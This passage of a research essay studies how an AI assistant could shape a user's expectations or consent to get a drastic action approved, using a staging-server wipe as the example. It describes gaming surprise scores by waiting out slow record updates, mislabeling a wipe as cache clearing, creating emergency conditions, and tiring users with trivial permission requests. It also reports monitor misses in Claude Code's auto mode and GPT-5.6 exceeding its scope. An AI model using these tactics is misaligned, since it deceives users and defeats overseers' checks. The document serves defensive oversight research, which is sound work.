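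Carroll and colleagues also examine objectives that depend less on the starting point. One judges the system by the preferences the person would have had without it, which is close to the no-action baseline. This objective gives up any improvement the system might make to the person's views, and it can still lead the system to push Derek into poetry. A stricter objective accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have, and in many cases only inaction meets that standard.

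Applied to expectations, the strict version would require an action to be unsurprising by both the original record and the user's current expectations. This protects the cache folder as well as the staging server, and it resembles the double scoring suggested earlier for gradual deletions. Kanwal and Tran criticise the strict objective because it would probably often make inaction the best choice in real settings. That matters less for an assistant that can stop and ask its user, though asking about everything new would soon become tiresome.

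Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may change a person's preferences and beliefs, rather than trying to prevent change. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure such changes. A designer could already use their distinction between the actions an AI system chooses and the way an interface presents them, which designers and institutions control. For example, a fixed warning template with fields for what the assistant will delete and whether anyone can recover it would leave the assistant less room to make a wipe sound routine.

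### Keeping the record up to date

People's answers can change within days. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same choice changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. Models trained on people's answers made more errors for people with unstable views, and these errors increased over time.

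These were moral choices, not forecasts of what software would do, and some of the changes were probably noise. Rough estimates are good enough for a surprise score when strategies are far apart, so such changes matter less for a wipe than for a closer decision, such as whether the assistant would search one more folder.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate populations of users with personal assistants. At each step, an assistant's model of its user moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. When λ is small, the model falls behind the user's values, and a strongly aligned assistant pulls its user back towards values they used to hold. Tomašev and colleagues argue for more adaptive systems, to avoid locking people into values that no longer suit their circumstances. The pull is an assumption of the simulation,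 not a finding about real users, and it concerns values. Something similar could happen with expectations, because an assistant bound by an old record keeps behaving as it did before, so the user keeps expecting that behaviour.

An assistant can get around a slowly updated record by waiting. Suppose an announcement has raised the user's credence in the wipe to one half, and the record moves 1 per cent of the way towards the user's current credence each day. The stored credence rises from 0.002 to 0.007 after one day and 0.012 after two. The score falls to 7.2 bits and then to 6.4, so a 7-bit limit would allow the wipe on the second day.

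A better repair is to let only a third party change the record, such as an administrator or a separate program that asks the user fixed questions at set intervals. The third party would accept changes caused by something other than the assistant, such as a new company policy or a new use for the cache folder, and reject those that came only from the assistant's messages. Entries could also expire when the system they describe changes. This takes someone's time, and the third party has to know enough about the work to tell where an expectation came from, which users often can't say themselves.

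### Letting honest information count

Fixing the expectation model before the interaction starts prevents bare announcements from lowering an action's surprise score, but it also prevents good reasons from doing so. For example, the wipe still scores 9 bits after a truthful report of malware on the staging server.

The repair is to record, before the interaction, some of the user's probabilities for actions in particular circumstances. For example, the user might say that a wipe is unlikely in general but has a probability of 0.4 if the security team confirms malware on the server. The wipe then scores 1.3 bits of surprise if the team has confirmed the malware, and 9 bits if only the assistant reports it.

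In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) similarly want a language model to change its answer in response to real evidence but not in response to pressure, phrasing or prestige. In their benchmark, the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence or as pressure depending only on the source's stated reliability. Their method works on what a model reports about its own beliefs, so it can't be applied directly to a model of someone else's expectations. But the benchmark shows that a designer would have to specify which sources may change the record and how reliable each of them is.

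The assistant must not be able to bring about the circumstances itself. Suppose the record lists emergency deletions as likely when the disk is completely full. An assistant that can write large files can fill the disk, so its decisions can again lower the surprise score. Conditions should also not depend on events that the assistant reports.

The record also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten true-or-false conditions have 1,024 combinations, and no user will answer questions about all of them. A designer could cover only a few circumstances, and the assistant would have to wait for outside confirmation even in an emergency.

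### Strategies that nobody listed

People can't assign a credence to something they haven't thought of. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that users may leave an outcome, such as a robot jumping onto a table, out of their instructions because they wrongly think it's impossible. A list of strategies will have similar gaps, and a capable assistant is likely to find them.

A designer could add an entry for "anything else", but each unlisted action should get only a small part of that entry's probability. If the user thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the assistant will do something not on the list, the entry as a whole scores 5.6 bits. If every unlisted action were given that score, a 7-bit limit would allow all of them, from a clever compression method to selling the server.

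The designer could also freeze a prediction method instead of a list. Before the interaction, the designer would train a program to take a description of any action and estimate how likely a typical user would think it is. The program can score actions that nobody foresaw, but it will be least reliable for actions unlike those in its training data, so regressional Goodhart failure is still possible.

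The safest fix is to treat an unlisted strategy as too surprising to use without asking. The user then loses, or at least has to wait for, some of the assistant's best ideas. A designer could soften the rule by letting the assistant try unlisted strategies on a copy of the system, or when the user can easily undo them.

### Calling a wipe "clearing caches"

With a fixed record, the assistant can't change an entry's credence, but it may be able to change which entry its action falls under. In the disk-space example, the record gives clearing caches a credence of 0.098. If the assistant labels the wipe "clear caches" and the scoring program accepts the label, the surprise score drops from 9 bits to 3.4. The wipe then nets about 6.6 and beats archiving, even though the user's expectations haven't changed.

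The label can be true, since wiping the server does clear its caches along with everything else. The assistant could also use a heading so broad that almost anything fits, such as "free disk space", or run a maintenance script with a harmless-sounding name that erases the server.

A designer can reduce this problem by scoring a command by its effects rather than by the assistant's description of it. The scoring program could first run the command on a copy of the system, then list which files would disappear and whether other copies exist. It would compare the results with headings written in advance and, if several fit, use the one with the highest surprise score. The wipe fits both "clear caches" and "destroy the only copy of a colleague's tests", so it would score 9 bits.

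The designer has to fix the headings beforehand, because the highest-score rule would block everything if the headings were made ever finer. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with their method, which requires a designer to divide the world into variables even though it is unclear how to "carve up reality".

Trial runs take time and computing power, and they can't show every effect. A test on a copy of the server won't show that a customer was about to download a file from the real one, and an email sent during a trial can't be taken back. The scoring program may also make mistakes that the assistant learns to exploit during training. Still, a program that checks which files are missing is harder to game than one that reads a label.

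### Expectations shaped before the record

Expectations recorded before an interaction may already have been influenced. A user who has watched the assistant delete test databases for a year may begin a new session by giving a database wipe a probability of 1 in 8, which is only 3 bits of surprise. Advertisements that praise an assistant for acting without tedious questions, or colleagues' stories about it, could have the same effect on someone who has never used it.

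Past sessions matter most, because they can restore the incentive that the fixed record was meant to remove. If the designer makes a new record before each session, an announcement in one session lowers the score in the next. Training that adds up rewards over many sessions could teach the assistant to exploit this.

Krueger and colleagues tried to weaken a similar incentive by moving learners between environments, so that they would benefit less often from their own influence. Farquhar and colleagues note that the learners eventually return to environments they have already affected, so the incentive doesn't disappear. In their recommender test, swapping slowed the drift in users' tastes at first but led to more drift in the end. Swapping would work even less well for a commercial assistant, since millions of users may be talking to copies with the same habits. Moving a copy to another user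 doesn't help if an identical copy has already taught that user to expect wipes.

One fix is to use a record of the user's expectations from before their first session, but this makes the record as out of date as possible. Another is to take the credences from people who have never used the assistant, though they may have seen the same advertisements as the user.

For a few irreversible actions, the designer could also cap the stored credence. If the credence for wiping a server is capped at 0.005, the wipe always scores at least 7.6 bits and fails a 7-bit limit, whatever users have come to expect. But the cap then acts as a ban on wiping servers rather than an estimate of what users expect, so the designer might as well write an explicit ban.

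## How can telling the user be kept separate from getting the user's consent?

A fixed expectation model removes the reward for announcing a wipe, but what the assistant may do still depends on a forecast. The alternative is to ask the user and let only their recorded permission change what the assistant may do. Under this rule, telling the user about an action does not authorize it. No published source seems to state the rule in quite these terms, although OpenAI and Anthropic both apply parts of it.

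### Two records

The system keeps a knowledge record and a permission record. The knowledge record contains what the assistant has told the user and what the user probably now expects, so every message from the assistant may change it. The permission record lists the actions the user has allowed, with any limits on them. The assistant can read but not change this record. When the user answers a request, a separate program stores the answer with the exact wording of the request. Before any drastic action, the program checks only the permission record.

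In the disk-space example, suppose the assistant asks, "May I wipe the staging server to free space? The tests on it would be lost for good." The user may ignore this, agree or refuse. In a fourth version, the assistant misdescribes the wipe by asking, "May I clear some temporary files on the staging server?", and the user agrees. The credences below are invented.

| User's response | Credence in the wipe | Surprise score | New entry in the permission record | May the assistant wipe the server? |
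|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 0.5 | 1 bit | None | No |
| Agrees | Almost 1 | About 0 bits | Wipe the staging server once | Yes |
| Refuses | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | Wipe refused | No |
| Agrees to the false description | 0.002 | 9 bits, or about 0 if the system accepts the label | Clear temporary files | No |

A 7-bit limit on surprise would allow the wipe after silence. It would also allow the wipe after a refusal, because the user thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the assistant will ignore her. If the assistant had often ignored refusals, the wipe would get an even lower surprise score, so the limit would give that assistant more freedom than an obedient assistant. The permission record allows the wipe only if the user agreed to a wipe.

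People can also consent to something they don't expect. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty imagines a patient who hears from a nurse that a doctor will pass a tube into their stomach to remove some cells. The patient is sure that the nurse is wrong and that the tube will carry a camera, but agrees to either procedure. The doctor then removes the cells. Dougherty argues that this consent is valid, meaning that it releases the doctor from a duty, even though the patient expected the other procedure. A surprise score would count against the doctor here, although the patient has no complaint.

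New information can still suspend a permission. If the user agreed to the wipe because the tests had a backup, and the assistant then finds that the backup failed, it has to ask again because the wipe would do more damage than she agreed to. But the assistant can't create a permission by giving her information, such as telling her that a backup exists.

### Keeping the assistant's words out of the decision

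OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 contains part of the rule. It ranks instructions by their source and gives the assistant's own messages no authority, the same as tool output or quoted text. An assistant that has written "I'm going to wipe the staging server" can't later treat that sentence as an instruction from the user.

Anthropic has built a similar separation into Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a separate model that reviews risky actions instead of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved something. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool output, the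 classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

The classifier treats anything the agent has chosen as unauthorised until the user approves it. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells the agent to cancel a job, and the agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier is meant to block this because the job may belong to someone else. The example resembles the GPT-5.6 incident with the virtual machines.

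Matching a permission to an action is the hard part. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and it let 17 per cent through, a rough figure given the small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted "approval-shaped evidence" that didn't cover the action. For instance, a user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, which doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history. A permission record would reduce such errors if each entry named the action and its effects, because the program wouldn't have to infer permission from a conversation.

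Hiding the agent's words from a checker can also hide what the user agreed to. If she replies only "yes", the checker needs the question to interpret her answer. The permission record therefore has to include the question, and somebody other than the agent should make sure the record is accurate.

An agent can also pass its own decision to another agent as an instruction. When Claude hands work to a sub-agent, its instruction appears where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks as if the user fully authorised it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier review the task before the handover, when it can still distinguish Claude's choice from the user's.

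### What makes a yes count

Philosophers disagree about what valid consent requires. Dougherty reports that Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp regard consent as an autonomous authorisation, for which the person must understand the action's nature, purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, but may have learned about them from anyone. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, instead regard consent as a communication by which one person sets aside another's obligations in a limited way. O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, argues that the best reason to take consent seriously is that it assures people that nobody has deceived or coerced them.

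On the first view, an assistant needn't explain a wipe to a user who already knows what it would destroy, while on the second, the two of them must have communicated about it. An assistant rarely knows for certain what its user understands, so in practice it should explain the wipe on either view. These authors wrote mainly about medicine and research, but their conditions apply fairly naturally to an assistant.

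The user must agree to a specific action. Manson and O'Neill point out that consent can't be completely specific and that more detail isn't always better, so the assistant doesn't have to list every command. But it does have to tell the user what they would care about, such as which server it will wipe and whether anyone can restore the files. Dougherty considers someone who agrees to an unspecified surprise and then gets punched. They could reasonably complain that they had agreed only to the kinds of surprise they had in mind. Similarly, a user who says "Do whatever you need to free some space" has agreed to ordinary cleanup but probably not to the loss of a colleague's work.

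The description must also be true and include the important risks. In another of Dougherty's cases, a doctor doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient signs the form, but would have refused if he had known. Dougherty's principle is that someone who fails in a duty to help another person decide can't rely on a choice that results from the failure. An assistant that calls a wipe "clearing temporary files" therefore can't rely on the user's yes.

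The assistant might not know about the tests. Dougherty compares a researcher who gave a patient radium in 1900, before anyone knew the danger, with one who did so in 2000 without mentioning the danger. Only the second failed in a duty to disclose. But an assistant can list the files on a server in seconds, so it has little excuse for not looking. Dougherty also argues that consent can be invalid because the person was in too poor a position to decide, even if nobody could have improved that position. If the assistant finds the tests after the user has agreed but before it starts the wipe, it should tell her and ask again.

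Users have some responsibility too. In Dougherty's view, people who choose not to read terms of a reasonable length can't complain that they didn't understand them. That wouldn't excuse an assistant that put the wipe on line 31 of a 40-line plan, since the assistant chose to make the notice hard to find.

The user must be able to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they consent. It also discusses patients who join their own doctor's study because they fear worse care if they refuse, although the doctor has never said this would happen. An assistant would put similar pressure on its user if it did careless work after each refusal. After a refusal, it should do the rest of the task as well as if it had never asked.

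A refusal also still counts when it rests on a misunderstanding that might invalidate consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors may not force safe and beneficial surgery on a competent patient who refuses it because of a simple misunderstanding. Similarly, if the user refuses to let the assistant wipe an infected server because she has misunderstood the malware report, the assistant may explain the report again but may not overrule her.

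The user also needs time to answer, so the assistant can't treat a short silence as agreement. Silence can express consent where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient watches a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't object. A user could set up such a convention by agreeing in advance that the assistant may archive old logs if she doesn't reply within two days, and that agreement then provides the permission. The assistant can't create the convention itself by writing "I'll assume that's fine unless I hear from you".

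Finally, the user must be able to change her mind. *Some limits of informed consent* recommends giving people control over how much information they receive and a chance to withdraw their consent. Withdrawing consent is easy while the assistant is archiving logs, but it can't restore a server that the assistant has wiped without a backup. Before an irreversible action, the assistant could make a copy or wait for a set period so that withdrawing consent would still make a difference.

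### The scope of autonomy

OpenAI's Model Spec lets the user approve a group of actions together, because being asked about every step would be tiresome. In the October 2025 edition, the assistant must work within a *scope of autonomy* that it and the user both understand. The scope specifies which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or using data), and when the assistant must stop to ask.

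A scope can be built into a product. For example, a user who switches on "auto-apply code" allows the assistant to edit files directly. The assistant can also propose a scope for a particular job, much as a consulting firm would. OpenAI wants scopes to grant only the access the job needs and to settle the most important uncertainties about what the user wants.

OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a partly structured form, called ScopeOfAutonomy, so that the platform can check and enforce it. It lists the fields of this record and separately gives an example in which a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant proposes a plan and asks the user to confirm it before booking anything. OpenAI doesn't put the trip into the record, but the entries might look like this:

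| Field | Possible entry for the London trip |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Flight, hotel and transport booking through the saved travel account |
| latest_time | 24 hours after approval |
| max_cost | $4,000 |
| tool_constraints | From San Francisco, arriving on 15 March and returning on 18 March; three nights near Canary Wharf |
| additional_details | Assume that the user prefers non-stop flights |

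Only the original user or developer can widen the scope. OpenAI allows no exceptions, even if a forbidden action seems to be in the user's interest. If the flights and hotel come to $4,600, the assistant should say so and ask for a higher limit. Telling the user the price changes the knowledge record but leaves max_cost at $4,000 until the user approves a new figure.

Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope, so an old permission can't remain in force for months without anyone noticing. The assistant may not hack, deceive people, acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. Any sub-agents and third parties it uses must keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop.

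The weakest point is how the user first approves the scope. The assistant writes the proposal, and the user may read it quickly and approve it all at once. A broad entry such as "free-text permission to tidy the server" would satisfy the format and allow almost anything. Models also don't always keep to a scope just because OpenAI has published the principle. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI calls the document partly a target for future behaviour. After OpenAI published the principle, GPT-5.6 Sol substituted three machines the user hadn't named. A permission record that the platform enforces would not rely on the model's restraint.

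### Influence the assistant would be willing to admit

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidance for Claude, treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This test works well against hidden influence. An assistant would hardly be comfortable telling the user that it had buried a notice so that nobody would read it, or that it had left archiving off a list of options to make a wipe look like the mildest one.

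An assistant can pass the test while influencing the user openly. It could write, "I'm wiping the server in ten seconds, and I'm telling you now so that it won't come as a surprise." The assistant has disclosed both the action and its reason for sending the message, but the user hasn't agreed to anything. The test also depends on what the assistant is comfortable with, and training that rewarded announcements could make it comfortable with this one.

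Besides the constitution's disclosure test, Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect the user's right to make decisions within their own purview, which would be a reason not to wipe the server without asking. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they accept that clear rules make sense when mistakes would be very serious or when a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Requiring permission for irreversible actions seems to be a good candidate for such a rule, though here the assistant is the one with a reason to manipulate. The disclosure test can catch an assistant that misleads someone into saying yes, while the permission record can stop one that is completely open but never asks.

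### Consent can be shaped too

If an assistant can change what people expect, it may also be able to change what they agree to. In the disk-space example, the wipe is worth 10 points to the assistant and archiving is worth 5. Suppose the assistant asks the user for permission and then does what she expects after giving her answer, so that surprise no longer matters. If she says yes with probability y, the assistant's expected payoff is 5 + 5y. Raising y by 10 percentage points adds half a point, so the assistant still gains by persuading her to say yes.

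The rule makes gaming harder, though, because the user now has to agree to the wipe. Under the surprise criterion, the assistant only had to make her think the wipe slightly more likely, even if she fully intended to object. The experiments on persuasion suggest that a capable assistant could sometimes get her to agree, for example by supplying many claims she has no time to check.

Medical ethics has the same problem with signed forms. According to *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care*, a patient's consent may be compromised if she lacked basic information, received an incentive without which she might have decided otherwise, or had no other way to prevent pregnancy. Her signature doesn't show whether any of these was the case. A permission record should therefore also show what the user saw before answering, which alternatives the assistant offered, and how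 often it had already asked.

### Approval fatigue

An assistant may not need to persuade its users if they have stopped reading its requests. Anthropic reported in its first account of auto mode that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. By comparison, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

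People who approve most commands aren't necessarily careless, since most commands are safe. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike its design rather than because they checked it more carefully for dangers. Anthropic therefore had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the company replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

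Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command, whereas auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain the low refusal rate, because more than four in five testers missed the danger even near the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it published the figures when it made auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a test environment and might have paid more attention if their own files had been at risk. But real users show signs of impatience too. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

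Computer security researchers had found similar effects with warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment, and found that people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it. Their attention declined more slowly when the warning's appearance kept changing.

An assistant can also shape consent by tiring the user. If training rewards it for getting approval, it may learn to send fifty trivial requests before the one that matters. Each request would be truthful and seem polite. The permission record would then correctly show that the user approved the wipe, but the user would have clicked without reading.

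### Fewer requests, better wording and firm limits

One answer is to ask less often and only about things that matter. OpenAI's Model Spec warns that a very narrow scope could get users into the habit of confirming everything. An assistant could archive logs without asking, since anyone can restore them, and ask only before actions that nobody can undo. The higher rejection rate for plans gives this some support, because people seem more willing to object to a whole proposal than to a single command.

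The assistant shouldn't be the one to decide which actions require asking the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. This reserves the user's attention for difficult cases, but the classifier can approve an action the user would have refused. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

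The fixed template suggested earlier for warnings could also serve as a form for requesting consent. A separate program would inspect the server and fill in the form: "Wipe staging server. Deletes 214 files that have no other copy. Alternative: archive old logs, which frees enough space for a month." The assistant could add its own argument below, clearly labeled as the assistant's. The form could also require the user to type the server's name, since that is harder to do without reading the form than clicking "approve" is.

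A proposal for psychology experiments offers a partial precedent. Some studies would fail if participants knew exactly what the researchers were testing. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* discusses Dave Wendler and Franklin Miller's suggestion that the consent form should state that it misdescribes part of the study, and that an independent ethics panel has confirmed the form's account of the main risks and benefits. Participants then don't have to rely only on researchers who want them to agree. A user's assistant has much less need to withhold anything, so the independent check should cover its whole description of what the user is agreeing to. Even a neutral description doesn't help a user who doesn't read it, so this approach works best when requests are rare.

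Some actions should stay forbidden whatever the user says, just as German courts can strike down an unfair term even if the customer has read and signed it. Claude Code's auto mode calls such actions "hard denies", and they include sending code or secrets to outsiders. The classifier is designed never to approve them, even if the user requests them, so a tired click on "approve" isn't enough to allow them. A user who insists can still leave auto mode or run the command herself.

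A user also can't consent on behalf of other people. Dougherty describes consent as working within a *personal domain*, the area over which someone has authority, such as their own body and property. The staging server may hold several developers' tests, and one developer can't give up the others' work, though a manager might have the authority to do so. The permission record should therefore show who has authority over each server or set of files, and the program should ignore a yes from anyone else.

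## Can comparison with people who never saw the AI's framing reveal expectation-shaping?

A permission record shows what the user agreed to, but not how much the assistant's messages changed what she expected. To measure that, an investigator needs to know what she would have expected without the messages. Nobody can observe this in a user who has already read them, but an investigator can estimate it for a group by showing the messages to some people and withholding them from others. An *unexposed evaluator* is someone who judges the action without having seen the assistant's account of it.

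No published study seems to have run this test on an assistant's surprise score. The design below combines standard methods from persuasion experiments and clinical trials.

### Three groups

Suppose the assistant wiped the staging server after a week of messages to its user. An investigator recruits 600 people who do similar work and randomly assigns 200 to each of three groups, or *arms*. Everyone reads the original request to free some disk space, and what they read next depends on the arm:

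- One arm reads the assistant's own messages, such as "Staging servers get wiped all the time. I'll take care of ours on Friday as part of routine housekeeping."
- Another reads a neutral notice written by someone else: "The disk will be full by Friday. Archiving old logs would free enough space for a month. Wiping the staging server would free enough for a year. The server holds 214 files that have no other copy."
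- The last arm reads nothing more.

The investigator then shows everyone the same list of strategies, including the wipe, and asks which ones they would expect the assistant to use. After they answer, the investigator tells everyone, in identical words, what the wipe destroyed and asks whether they would have accepted it. The questions come in this order because people who already knew what the assistant had done might overstate how much they had expected it. Putting the wipe on the list may make it seem more likely, but this happens in all three arms, so it distorts the differences between arms less than it distorts the percentage in each arm.

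The notice has to leave out the assistant's plan. If it said that the assistant would wipe the server on Friday, nearly everyone who read it would expect the wipe, and a bare announcement would look like harmless information. Without the plan, the notice differs from the messages in everything the assistant added to the facts or omitted, including the announcement and the claim that wipes are routine. "Framing" here means all of these differences.

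### Reading the results

The results in this table are invented:

| | Assistant's messages | Neutral notice | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the wipe | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Would accept the wipe | 20% | 18% | 15% |

The facts in the notice raise the share who expect the wipe from 10 to 35 per cent, so information accounts for 25 points. The assistant's framing accounts for another 25. With 200 people per arm, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the framing part is

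0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) = 0.25 ± 0.095

or roughly 15 to 35 points.

Framing raises acceptance by only 2 points, and the messages and facts together raise it by only 5. People who read the messages were six times as likely to expect the wipe as those who saw only the task, but four in five of them would still have refused it. This gap between expecting the wipe and accepting it is the sign of expectation-shaping.

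The acceptance result is less certain than it looks, because the interval for the 2-point change runs from about −6 to 10. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 1,300 people per arm. Framing moved expectation 23 points more than acceptance, and the investigator should also test this gap directly instead of noting that one change is statistically significant and the other isn't. If people's two answers were unrelated, the interval for the gap would be about 11 to 35 points. The real interval depends on how often people who expect the wipe also accept it.

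The split between information and framing depends on the scale. If we treat the three percentages as credences, the wipe has 3.3 bits of surprise with the task alone, 1.5 with the notice and 0.7 with the messages. Information accounts for 1.8 bits of the fall and framing for only 0.8, although they were equal in percentage points. Framing can still change the verdict, since under a limit of 1 bit the wipe would fail after the notice and pass after the messages. An investigator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

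### Why two arms are not enough

The facts in the notice account for half of the rise in expectation from 10 to 60 per cent, and any honest report would have included them. Researchers who ran only the first and last arms would mistakenly attribute all 50 points to the assistant.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which studies how to evaluate explanations of AI predictions, has a similar problem with its control condition. In that condition, the evaluator classifies a case without AI help. In the others, the evaluator also gets an AI prediction with an explanation. The paper notes that a comparison with the control therefore can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

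Without the task-only arm, the investigator would still find the 25-point framing effect, but wouldn't know how surprising the wipe was to begin with or whether the notice itself had made it more or less surprising.

Three arms and two questions can separate cases that look the same when only expectation is measured with and without the messages. In each cell of this invented table, the figures are for the assistant's messages, the notice and the task alone, in that order:

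| Case | Expected the wipe | Would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation-shaping | 60%, 35%, 10% | 20%, 18%, 15% |
| Truthful report of malware | 60%, 58%, 10% | 55%, 54%, 15% |
| Persuasion | 60%, 35%, 10% | 50%, 18%, 15% |

In the malware case, the notice includes the security team's finding and changes people's minds almost as much as the assistant does. The persuasion case is harder to interpret because the assistant may have made a good argument that the notice left out, or it may have misled people into approving. The percentages don't show which happened, so somebody has to read the messages and check their claims.

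### What clinical trials show about blinding

Medical researchers have long worried that people who know which treatment a patient received will judge the result differently. Many trials therefore have a *blinded* assessor, who doesn't know the treatment, examine the patient. For example, *PRECIOUS*, the analysis plan for a trial of treatments for elderly stroke patients, has three trained, blinded assessors score video recordings of interviews with the patients.

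*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured the bias using 21 trials, with 4,391 patients in total, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed.

| | Failures found by blinded assessors | Failures found by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the experimental treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
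| Control patients | 686 | 563 | −18% |

Unblinded assessors overlooked failures in both groups, but more often among patients who had received the experimental treatment. On average, this exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio (the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it) by 36 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 57. A true ratio of 0.80 would therefore appear as about 0.51.

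The two kinds of assessor still agreed on 78 per cent of assessments in the median trial, and reclassifying about 3 per cent of patients would have removed the bias. High agreement between exposed and unexposed evaluators would therefore be poor evidence that an assistant's framing had no effect. An effect would appear as disagreements that mostly go the same way.

The bias was similar when assessors used a scale instead of a yes-or-no judgement. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues found in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect size by 68 per cent across 16 trials, though the interval runs from 14 to 230 per cent.

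Broader reviews are less clear. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, in *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), combined 47 studies and found moderate-certainty evidence that trials without blinded assessors overestimate benefits. Comparisons within the same trials showed the odds ratio exaggerated by 14 per cent. Pitre and colleagues report that one large study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found no evidence that blinding makes a difference, but that its results were imprecise enough to allow bias in either direction.

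The kind of outcome may explain part of the disagreement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no average effect in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, but clear exaggeration for subjective ones. Two of its three estimates for subjective outcomes match those of Hróbjartsson and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. Still, hope plausibly has little influence on a death count and more on a judgement of how well someone is walking. Judging whether a wipe was acceptable is also subjective, unlike counting the deleted files.

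These trials support keeping evaluators away from the assistant's account, but we can't use them to predict how much the account would affect evaluators' judgments. An unblinded assessor knows which treatment the patient received and may hope that it works, while a person who reads the assistant's messages is exposed to arguments, which could influence them more or less than that knowledge and hope would.

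### Evaluators with and without an AI's explanation

Recent studies of AI advice come closer to the assistant's case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI with or without an explanation in ordinary language. The explanation raised the share who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When the advice was wrong, 40.0 per cent overrode it without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanation's effect did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the study gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. They may just have made people a little more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct.

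Some explanations help people judge claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let readers check the analysis behind a chatbot's claim. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they seemed to rate false claims as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation. So an unexposed evaluator isn't always the better judge, because the assistant's account may contain evidence worth checking. The notice should include any such evidence, so that the comparison doesn't count it as framing.

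*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment with a similar structure. It randomly assigned 10,101 people to three arms. People in two of the arms chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, and in only one of those was the model told to use manipulative tactics. People in the third arm read fixed information cards. Everyone rated their views on a 100-point scale before and after, then decided whether to act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

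Effects on people's views didn't always match effects on their actions. In the health task, where people chose between two invented food supplements, the model with manipulative instructions changed their preference more often than the cards did. But the three arms didn't differ significantly in how many people asked to consult an adviser or paid for a trial of the supplement. In the finance task, both models had more effect than the cards on people's views and on whether they invested their own bonus. These results support asking about expectation and acceptance separately.

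The researchers chose the cards to favour one option, so the experiment shows how much a chat adds to one-sided information. It has no arm without information. A chat also differs from a card in length and in being interactive, which confounds the comparison. In the three-arm test, a notice about as long as the assistant's messages would remove the difference in length.

### What outsiders don't know

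Evaluators who never saw the AI's framing may know too little about the user's situation to judge an action. If the user's team agreed last month that anyone may wipe the staging server, an outsider who calls the wipe unacceptable is wrong. An outsider could also assume that "staging" means "disposable" and accept a wipe that the developers whose tests are on the server would strongly object to.

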